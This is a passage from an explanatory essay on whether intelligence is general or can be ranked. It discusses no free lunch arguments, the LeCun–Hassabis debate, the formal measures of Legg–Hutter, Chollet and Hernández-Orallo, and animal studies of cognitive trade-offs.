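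Hoel responds to this kind of example by saying that someone could strap a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and keep adding tools, but that wouldn't produce one good tool for everything. He thinks combining programs runs into the same problem.

The reader who had mentioned the lizards replied that adding tools to a sledgehammer makes it heavier, but a computer doesn't need special circuits for chess before someone decides to play. It is more like a key-copying machine, which can copy a huge number of different keys without containing a separate machine for each. Hoel is right that extra programs take up storage and computing time, but the amount can be tiny. A chess program doesn't make a laptop noticeably worse at anything else.

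The energy argument has a similar limitation. It compares a generalist and a specialist with the same amount of energy, but one mind may have far more than another. Another of Hoel's readers imagined a supercomputer with 10,000 times the calculating power of a human brain. If it divided that power equally among 1,000 unrelated tasks, each task would still get ten times as much as the whole brain has. More calculation doesn't guarantee more skill, but the energy argument doesn't rule out such a machine beating people at all 1,000 tasks.

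The tasks may also have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn that it can hurt performance when they compete for the same capacity, an effect called negative transfer. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes generality and specialisation as two ends of a trade-off curve. A single system might do everything if becoming more general means giving up little specialised performance, but there might be many specialists if it means giving up a lot. The theorems don't show which is true, because they don't specify how much the tasks we care about have in common.

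Even a steep trade-off among the best designs wouldn't show that humans are among them. The reader who raised the lizards thought there was probably no best intelligence, only a large class of designs with different strengths, all of them far above us. The example with three agents shows how there can be no best design even if several are better than us. Neither A nor C dominates the other, but both would dominate an agent that scored 3 on every task.

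### Can one system do everything that matters?

A system might also lose to the best specialists at some tasks and still do everything people want from it. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards doubts this. *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes an interview in which Richards said the no free lunch theorem proves that nothing can be "literally good at anything". Richards acknowledged that the set of all possible tasks includes many that nobody cares about, and that humans prove a fairly general intelligence is possible. But he didn't expect a single system ever to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat with someone about their grandmother's latest visit.

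Byrnes replies that a system needn't have all these skills in advance. If an AI as general as a competent person had to predict how a protein folds, it could download DeepMind's program AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it could read the scientific papers and try to invent it. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out how to build a system for each may be similar. Byrnes thinks the mathematician John von Neumann might have solved these problems, given thirty years, a computer cluster and the relevant literature for each.

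This reply is strongest against the claim of impossibility. It moves the question from performance to adaptability, where one learner may cover many unrelated tasks. But Byrnes offers the von Neumann example only as a conjecture, and it leaves open whether inventing solutions is one ability or several. One inventor might be better with proteins and another with traffic, and we would again have to decide how much each counts.

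Richards also asked whether a society of specialists that calls on different members for different tasks would count as an AGI. Byrnes says it certainly would. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, he imagines an AI that does the work of every laboratory and university in the world, with members who think a thousand times faster than humans and can copy themselves at will. He says nobody would hesitate to call this superintelligent, yet it wouldn't violate any no free lunch theorem, and it still couldn't predict the rolls of a fair die better than anyone else.

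Goldfeder and colleagues similarly want researchers to build the strongest specialists and combine them where necessary. They think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. Byrnes could accept that a protein specialist would fold proteins best, but he would count it as part of the larger system that built it or used it when needed.

### LeCun against Hassabis

The same issues came up in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun made his remarks on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in *EP20* (2025), published on 15 December. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, one of the podcast's hosts, later wrote the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence with LeCun and two others.

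LeCun said that people seem general to themselves because they can only think of problems they are able to grasp. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many we can't imagine. He also said that people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

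The chess example supports LeCun's claim that people are specialised, but it doesn't fit his explanation of why they fail to notice. People can imagine chess, and they know that computers beat them at it. Fast Company also reports other researchers' objection that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with something like a calculator.

The Decoder reported that Hassabis responded to the chess example by saying it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, wrote that Hassabis was right.

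Hassabis also appealed to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He said that a general system of this kind could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine in this sense. They add that the question misses the point, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Kelly made a similar objection in 2017, arguing that all general-purpose computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, but that real ones don't, and how long a computation takes can be a matter of life or death.

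LeCun has used vision to show how small a share of all possible problems a mind can learn to solve. If an image consists of a million dots, each black or white, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. The human visual system can learn almost none of these ways.

But the same is true of every physical system. Storing a typical way of sorting the images would take 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80. No brain or computer could store even one such sorting, so the count doesn't show that people are more specialised than anything else. It also doesn't prevent comparisons. A human and a lizard can both learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but the human's fraction could still be much larger, or include nearly all of the lizard's.

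Hassabis's argument doesn't produce a scale either. With unlimited memory and time, an old home computer could run any program that a supercomputer can. If being general just means being able to compute anything in principle, the two are equally general. They differ in what they can do with limited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise these limits, which is a good objection to Hassabis, but it also lets them rank minds by how much each can learn with a given amount of time, memory and data.

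Their own measure of progress is how quickly a system acquires new skills. To turn that into a single ranking, they would have to say how much each skill counts. They limit the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", to exclude endless useless ones, but they don't define utility. They say it could mean economic value or whatever society agrees on, and that the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it would affect the ranking.

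### Differences about words and differences about facts

Part of the dispute is about the word "general". In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes distinguishes saying that Boston has nice weather in general, which allows for some rainy days, from saying that a mathematician has a general proof, which allows for no exceptions. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling humans general because there are many tasks humans can't do. Hassabis calls humans general because they can learn so many different things.

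Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Neither side doubts that computers beat people at chess. If we describe these abilities without calling them general or specialised, the two sides agree about most of them, which suggests that much of the disagreement is verbal.

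They also agree more about superhuman AI than their language suggests. An AI that could learn to exceed people at every task they can do would dominate people on those tasks once it had learned them. It would come close to meeting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass people at all intellectual activities. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the name AGI, but they don't think such a system is impossible, and they propose it as the goal of the field.

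They anticipate the objection that this is just semantics, and reply that wording matters when it defines a field's goal. If researchers think humans are the model of generality, they may try to imitate people and overlook useful abilities that people lack. This is a reasonable concern about research priorities, but it doesn't affect whether one mind can be superior to another.

Other disagreements would remain even if both sides stopped using the word "general". They could still disagree about how much learning one task helps with another, or about whether a single system could match a collection of specialists with an acceptable amount of resources. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether human abilities depend so closely on our bodies and culture that a better brain would make little difference. No theorem about all possible problems can answer these questions.

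LeCun and Hassabis have also disagreed about existing AI systems, but at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, both said that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, were not a path to human-level intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis described the systems of the time as "nowhere near" it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun later suggested language models weren't intelligent at all. In his view, real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge or skills.

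That standard doesn't fit well with the idea that minds can't be compared. If intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, one system can have more of it than another, even if neither is universal. Whether all systems can be ranked in a single order depends on whether the ones that do well on one kind of unfamiliar problem also tend to do well on others.

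## Formal definitions that give every agent a score

Anyone who ranks minds by their success at unfamiliar problems has to decide which problems to include and how much each one counts. Some researchers have built that decision into a formal definition of intelligence. Such a definition gives every agent a number, which puts all agents in a single order. But if the definition leaves something unspecified, the order may depend on how that gap is filled.

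### Expected reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar whenever it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time. If each coin has an 80 per cent chance of heads, that guess is right only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for guessing two heads. An agent that keeps count can find out which guess is better and switch to it.

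The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, so games of chance are included.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The limit of 1 keeps this total finite. It also removes the need for a separate rule for comparing early rewards with late ones, because each environment has its own schedule.

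K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simpler environments get more weight, as they do under the universal distribution. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. These weights add up to at most 1, so every agent gets a score between 0 and 1. Any two agents therefore either tie or one ranks above the other.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward good reasoning more than luck. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as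 the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Under their weighting, agents that expect simple patterns to continue will do better on average, even though this expectation occasionally harms them.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to order some simple agents without calculating exact scores. They rank a basic learner above an agent that acts at random. The basic learner records how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and usually repeats the best action. It also ranks above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because chess is complex enough to have little weight in the formula and Deep Blue would fail to exploit even trivial patterns anywhere else. A learner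 that keeps records of the last two rounds ranks higher still, since it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward.

AIXI gets the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs.

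Experiments can't easily settle this, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. One approach is to test agents in a large sample of environments, each defined by a randomly generated program.

### Two reference machines, two orders

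The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine, the general-purpose computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits for any environment. But each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, and the number of bits can differ between environments.

A version of the game with the notes shows how this can reverse a ranking. A player keeps the notes only by surviving to the end, and all twenty together are worth a reward of 1. Nobody gets shot in the plain game, but saying yes in round 13 of the gunman game is fatal. Agent D says yes in every round. Agent E says yes only in even-numbered rounds, so it collects ten notes and survives either game. On the first machine, the plain game takes 3 bits to describe and the gunman game takes 10. On the second machine, the plain game takes 10 bits and the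 gunman game takes 3.

| Environment | Reward for D | Reward for E | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 1 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
| Gunman game | 0 | 0.5 | 1/1,024 | 1/8 |

If these were the only environments, D would score 0.125 on the first machine and 0.001 on the second, while E would score about 0.063 on both. A difference of seven bits in each description is enough to put E far ahead on the second machine.

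Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same thing can happen when all computable environments count. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. AIXI has the highest score on the machine used to define it, but a score close to zero on some other machine. Hutter had himself introduced AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

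To show this for AIXI, Leike and Hutter use an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. They then choose a machine on which this environment has nearly all the weight. This makes the distances between scores as arbitrary as their order. If the environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, depending on its first action.

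AIXI can also behave badly if its designer chooses a bad machine for it. Suppose a very short program on this machine describes a world that seems normal as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. AIXI will then follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. For instance, the policy might predict every third binary digit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, which is worse than the half it would get right by tossing a coin.

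A learner that only predicts would recover from a bad start like this. It sees the correct digit after every guess, so it soon gives less weight to programs that predict badly. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so while it follows the policy, it gets no evidence that other actions are safe.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, we can construct an environment that leads them to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Another environment can reverse these rewards, so each agent outperforms the other in at least one environment.

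The no free lunch theorems led to the same conclusion about search algorithms compared across all possible functions. Legg and Hutter correctly point out that those theorems don't apply to their measure, since it doesn't weight all environments equally. But because no agent dominates another, the weights alone determine the order, and choosing a different machine can reverse the order of any two agents that behave differently.

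An agent that suits our world may also rank below one that doesn't. *Universal Intelligence* gives AIXI the highest score, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving software would drive better because it starts with a lot of knowledge about our environment, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

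*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to giving simple environments more weight and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for doing so.

### Attempts to repair the measure

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this, because Leike and Hutter used machines they call unnatural. A flexible learner could still score higher than Deep Blue under every ordinary programming language.

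It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, but found that no stable set of probabilities exists. One could instead accept only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

Leike and Hutter also consider a standard that doesn't depend on the machine. An agent called BayesExp, which explores much more than AIXI, meets it. In any computable environment, BayesExp's performance approaches, on average over time, the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. But an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent either meets the standard or doesn't, so the standard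 gives no way to score agents that fall short.

Ebtekar and colleagues later proposed measuring simplicity relative to what a learner already has. This is a partial answer because it explains why one machine might be the right one for a particular learner. However, the proposal concerns prediction, and two agents with different background knowledge would still have different machines. Ranking the agents on one scale would require choosing one of those machines or a third.

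### Efficiency in acquiring skill

An agent's universal intelligence depends only on how much reward it gets, not on how it chooses its actions. Leike and Hutter show that a program could score almost as high as AIXI by storing a table of what AIXI would do up to some fixed round. Legg and Hutter accept this, and consider an agent that can solve a huge range of problems intelligent even if it looks up the answers in an absurdly large table.

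Chollet takes the opposite view. Having argued in 2017 that general intelligence doesn't exist, Chollet proposed a formula in 2019 for how efficiently a system acquires skill within a chosen range of tasks. In simplified notation, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ p(C) × G / (B + E) ].

The average runs over a scope, a set of tasks chosen in advance. Value is how much someone cares about reaching the required level of skill at a task. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The score counts only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time scores lower than one that always succeeds.

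The other three terms are amounts of information relative to the length of the solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task well enough. B, which Chollet calls the system's priors, is how much of the solution the system contains before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives in training. If a slow learner has to see something five times before absorbing it, all five times count towards E.

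G, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both might be that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that wasn't needed in the past.

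Suppose three programs learn to play a board game equally well, and the solution is 1,000 bits long. The last column gives G / (B + E) for each program.

| Program | Priors (B) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (G) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The fast learner starts with 100 bits of the solution and gets the other 900 from training. The slow learner starts with the same 100 bits but needs many of the examples repeated. The third program's designers supplied 800 bits, so it has little left to work out. It is the least intelligent of the three by Chollet's measure, but it would probably do best in this game by Legg and Hutter's measure because it would start winning sooner.

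Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both reward systems that learn quickly from data. Legg and Hutter don't count using less computing power as part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The two definitions differ mainly on built-in knowledge, which counts against a system only in Chollet's formula.

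That makes Chollet's measure better for comparing learners and worse for predicting what a system will achieve. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". Chollet might not object, since the 2019 paper presents its definition as one useful option among many.

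### A scope built around people

Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. People can handle tasks that neither they nor their ancestors had met before, such as playing the piano or doing linear algebra. He calls this extreme generalisation. It covers a far wider range than the problems that guided human evolution, but a narrow one compared with all conceivable tasks. People are good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four. They also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to plan more than a few years ahead.

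Designers of intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, so the tests can't show how narrow that range of tasks is. Designers also check the tests against things people value, such as success at school. A general factor in the results therefore doesn't show how people would do on anything else.

Chollet concludes that researchers should measure machines against a human scope. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", so he considers a single absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's the wrong goal. He still allows that a machine could be more intelligent than people within the human scope, and he sees no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as possible.

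A fair comparison also requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet suggests using tasks that assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as the basics of number and geometry, and the facts that objects don't vanish and that some things act for a purpose. He designed the ARC benchmark on this principle, avoiding language and other learned knowledge so that neither people nor machines benefit from having more of it.

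The formula can rank two systems only if both are scored with the same scope and values. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it depends on a reference machine and nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet measures information as a share of the solution, so a few extra bits from a different machine make little difference when solutions are long. The choice of scope and values is likely to matter much more than the choice of machine.

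### Generality separate from capability

Both of these formulas combine how much an agent can do with how evenly its abilities are spread. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures the two separately. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. A simple assistant that can do all easy tasks and no hard ones is therefore fully general but not very capable.

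Suppose a test has four kinds of task (words, numbers, maps and music) and four levels of difficulty, with one task of each kind at each level. An all-rounder solves all the tasks at the two easiest levels and no others. A specialist solves all the number and map tasks but no others. Each solves 8 of the 16 tasks, so they have the same average score.

To distinguish between them, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), at each difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. The spread of the curve is

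S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh,

and generality is 1/S. The quantity M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it. The spread is then zero and generality is infinite. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1.

| Agent | Success rate at levels 1 to 4 | Average score | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
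|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The specialist's success doesn't depend on difficulty, so its normalised generality is 0. An agent that solved only the eight hardest tasks would also average 50 per cent and have a capability of 2, but its normalised generality would be −1.

These calculations don't group tasks by kind, which is an advantage if nobody knows in advance how a specialist's abilities are divided up. Comparing scores across a few predefined categories can be misleading. In an example from the paper, two agents both average 0.625 over six groups of tasks that differ in difficulty. One is reliably good at easy tasks, but its scores drop sharply on hard ones. The other has more even scores across the groups and so looks more general, but it always fails at one kind of task.

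High generality would make it much easier to rank agents. If two agents are both fully general according to the same measure of difficulty, the more capable one can do everything the other can. A group of such agents could be ranked on a single scale without anyone choosing weights. Researchers can measure how close real agents come to this.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed results from people, animals and machines on tests including mazes, letter sequences and video games. Normalised generality averaged about 0.5 in six analyses that based difficulty on the tasks themselves, and about 0.75 in seven others that based it on how agents had performed. The second method partly builds in its result, because the easy tasks are then roughly the ones that agents tend to get right. Averages for single tests ranged from 0.28, for rats remembering smells, to 0.91, for people, chimpanzees and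 orangutans on a set of tests for primates. By this measure, some groups came close to fitting a single scale, while others were far from it.

The letter sequences are a real example of how the two measures can differ. Forty-eight people and twelve computer programs had to fill in missing letters. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet and did very well. But they were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard sequences of that type and missed easy ones of other types. On another test, however, a group of simple learning programs was about as capable as the human group and more general.

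These results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. In one analysis, 419 programs sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first counted a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. They then measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify each flower. By that measure, a different program was the most capable, and the most general was a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between groups.

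The all-rounder and the specialist could change places in the same way. If we rated all number and map tasks as easier than any word or music task, the specialist would become the fully general agent. The specialist would also become fully general if we removed the word and music tasks from the test, and its capability would rise to 4, twice that of the all-rounder.

### Where the weights come from

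Each definition gives a coherent scale once someone has chosen which tasks count and how much. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, but they must first choose a reference machine. Chollet chooses a human scope and assigns a value to each task in it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues need a set of tasks and a measure of difficulty, and their capability score gives equal weight to equal steps in difficulty. None of these definitions derives a distribution of tasks without assumptions, and the no free lunch theorems give no reason to expect that anyone could.

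In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) builds this dependence into the definition of generality, which is an agent's expected performance under a stated distribution of tasks, with stated limits on time, memory and other resources. In Majumdar's view, a claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify a distribution. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, if the change gives more weight to tasks on which the system fails badly.

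That result is about whether a system passes a threshold, and a tiny change can move a system near any threshold below it. Rankings are more stable. If performance on each task lies between 0 and 1 and two people's distributions differ by 1 per cent of the total probability, they will agree about the order of any two agents whose average scores are more than 0.02 apart. People who disagree more about which tasks matter will agree about fewer pairs. They will still agree about a pair if one agent does at least as well as the other on every task that either person cares about.

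## What animals show about trade-offs between abilities

If every gain in one mental ability meant a loss in another, we could rank very few pairs of minds without first deciding how much each task matters. Biologists have looked for such losses by breeding animals for better learning and by giving the same animals many different tests.

A better mind might need more energy, slow an animal's growth or leave it with fewer offspring. It might also make the animal worse at some other mental task, and only this kind of drawback counts directly against a single scale. A fish that learns quickly but has few young could still do better than other fish at every mental task.

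### What better learning costs the body

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Hours later, Mery and Kawecki offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that hadn't been bitter. After about 15 generations, the flies had become much better at avoiding the jelly that used to be bitter. In 2003, Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from these populations competed less well than larvae from control populations, whether or not the better learners ever used this ability.

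Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well than others early in life, though the difference disappeared with age. *The quick are the dead* lists similar trade-offs from other experiments. Flies bred for learning had shorter lives, and male worms bred to learn smells were less active and survived less well, although they fathered more offspring.

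Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size rather than learning ability, starting with three stocks of 75 pairs each. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they let each pair breed before killing the parents and weighing their brains, because a guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive. Offspring of the quarter of pairs with the heaviest brains for their body length started the large-brained lines, and those of the bottom quarter started the small-brained lines.

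The large-brained and small-brained lines of fish differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons. The large-brained females did better at a task that involved learning about numbers. They tended to have fewer offspring but survived better among predators.

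The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this experiment showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size made no difference to how 96 females approached a test in which the rewarded choice kept switching. In these experiments, a larger brain helped with some mental tasks and not with another. Large-brained fish had fewer offspring, but none of the results shows one mental ability getting worse as another improved.

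Even the physical drawbacks of faster learning can be small. *What are the costs of learning?* compares control lines of parasitoid wasps, whose young develop inside other insects, with lines selected for fast learning. The fast learners lived as long as the control wasps, stored as much fat and carried as many eggs. The phases of their memory did not differ either, and this is one of the few selection experiments to check whether faster learning impairs another mental ability. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning gradually declined towards its original level once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

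### Trade-offs between one mental ability and another

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, collected proposed trade-offs from biology, psychology and engineering. They organise these around four properties that any working system needs to some degree: performance (how well it does its job), efficiency (how little time, energy or memory it uses), robustness (how well it copes with noise and damage) and flexibility (how wide a range of inputs it can handle). Improving one usually makes at least one other worse. The evidence varies widely between cases.

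| Proposed trade-off | Why it might arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | A quick decision uses less information | Experiments in many species, on tasks from vision to foraging |
| Exploring and exploiting | Time spent looking for something better is time not spent on the best known option | Theory of search and learning, and studies of foraging and mate choice |
| Planning and habit | A detailed model of the world adapts quickly to change but takes more time and memory | Theory of learning, and signs that brains use both methods |
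| Breadth and specialist skill | A generalist has to keep track of more kinds of information | Mixed, and mostly from insects |
| Stability and flexibility | A memory that resists distraction is harder to update | Mostly computer models of neural networks, and a proposed role for dopamine |

The trade-off between speed and accuracy has the best experimental support, but it mainly applies within a single mind. People taking a test can make fewer mistakes by slowing down. The trade-off doesn't prevent one person from beating another on both measures, because someone who processes information faster might be both quicker and more accurate.

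An animal can also be too persistent or not persistent enough. Suppose it gathers a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the berries on a bush in t seconds, and then needs 5 seconds to reach the next bush. It gathers berries fastest by leaving each bush after about 2.9 seconds. Staying for 10 seconds lowers its rate by 36 per cent, and leaving after one second lowers it by 28 per cent. Drugs that increase attention may have mixed effects for a similar reason. The psychologists Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs.

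This is a good argument against assuming that more of any mental trait is always better, but not against ranking minds, because the best time to leave depends on the bushes. Where bushes vary, an animal that notices how quickly the berries are running out can do better than any animal with a fixed habit, patient or impatient.

A brain can also keep two methods and use each where it works best. Mammals have a fast but inaccurate circuit for reacting to predators and a slower, more accurate one. Statisticians do something similar when they average the predictions of many models that each have little systematic error but are sensitive to noise. Averaging cancels much of the noise and keeps the systematic error low, but it takes more computation. In both cases, extra resources ease a conflict between two abilities. What remains is mostly a need for more tissue, energy or computing time, which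 doesn't count directly against a single scale.

A case would count against a single scale of general intelligence if getting better at one thing made a mind worse at another, whatever its settings. London taxi drivers, who must memorise the layout of the city, may be an example. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported in 2006 that they were worse than bus drivers at learning new spatial information. The taxi drivers also had a larger rear part and a smaller front part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. But the study compared people who had already chosen their jobs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

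An exceptional memory could also have drawbacks. In 1968 the psychologist Alexander Luria described a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because their expressions kept changing and he noticed every change. Forgetting details plausibly helps people generalise, but we can't conclude from one unusual man that a better memory normally makes people worse at generalising.

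The best-known candidate for a trade-off between species comes from a memory test given to chimpanzees and humans. In a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals were shown for about two-thirds of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. When the numerals were shown for only a fifth of a second, the students' success rate fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu's stayed near 80. Matsuzawa later suggested that our ancestors gave up this kind of memory as they acquired language.

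Ayumu had practised far more than the students, however. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained people on the same task, and the trained people matched Ayumu's accuracy. Young chimpanzees may still have a natural advantage, since nobody has ruled out that people need more practice to reach the same level. But if people can reach it without losing language, having language can't require being bad at the task.

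Experiments on mice even suggest that some abilities help each other. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a study in which researchers gave 29 mice extensive training in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The trained mice then did better across a set of other learning tasks, largely because they had become better at ignoring distractions. If working memory competed with those other abilities, the training should have made the mice worse at them.

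### General factors within a species

Researchers more commonly give many animals of one species a set of different tests. If the same animals tend to do well on all of them, the results yield a general factor like the one Spearman proposed for people. Such a factor is evidence that differences between individuals are partly general, although abilities can correlate positively even when there are trade-offs between them.

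Burkart and colleagues find the strongest evidence in mice. A typical set of tests includes finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. In most studies, a single factor accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the differences in scores. In one study of 241 mice, the figure was 38 per cent. Mice that score highly on this factor also do better on separate tests of reasoning.

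The factor doesn't seem to be just calmness or physical fitness. In one experiment, 43 mice took the usual tests and 21 others, including tests of running, balance and reactions to stress. The general factor had little to do with the animals' senses, movement or fear, though mice that explored more tended to score higher. Researchers don't always find such a factor. In another experiment, with 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in scores, and the researchers concluded that there was no general ability to measure.

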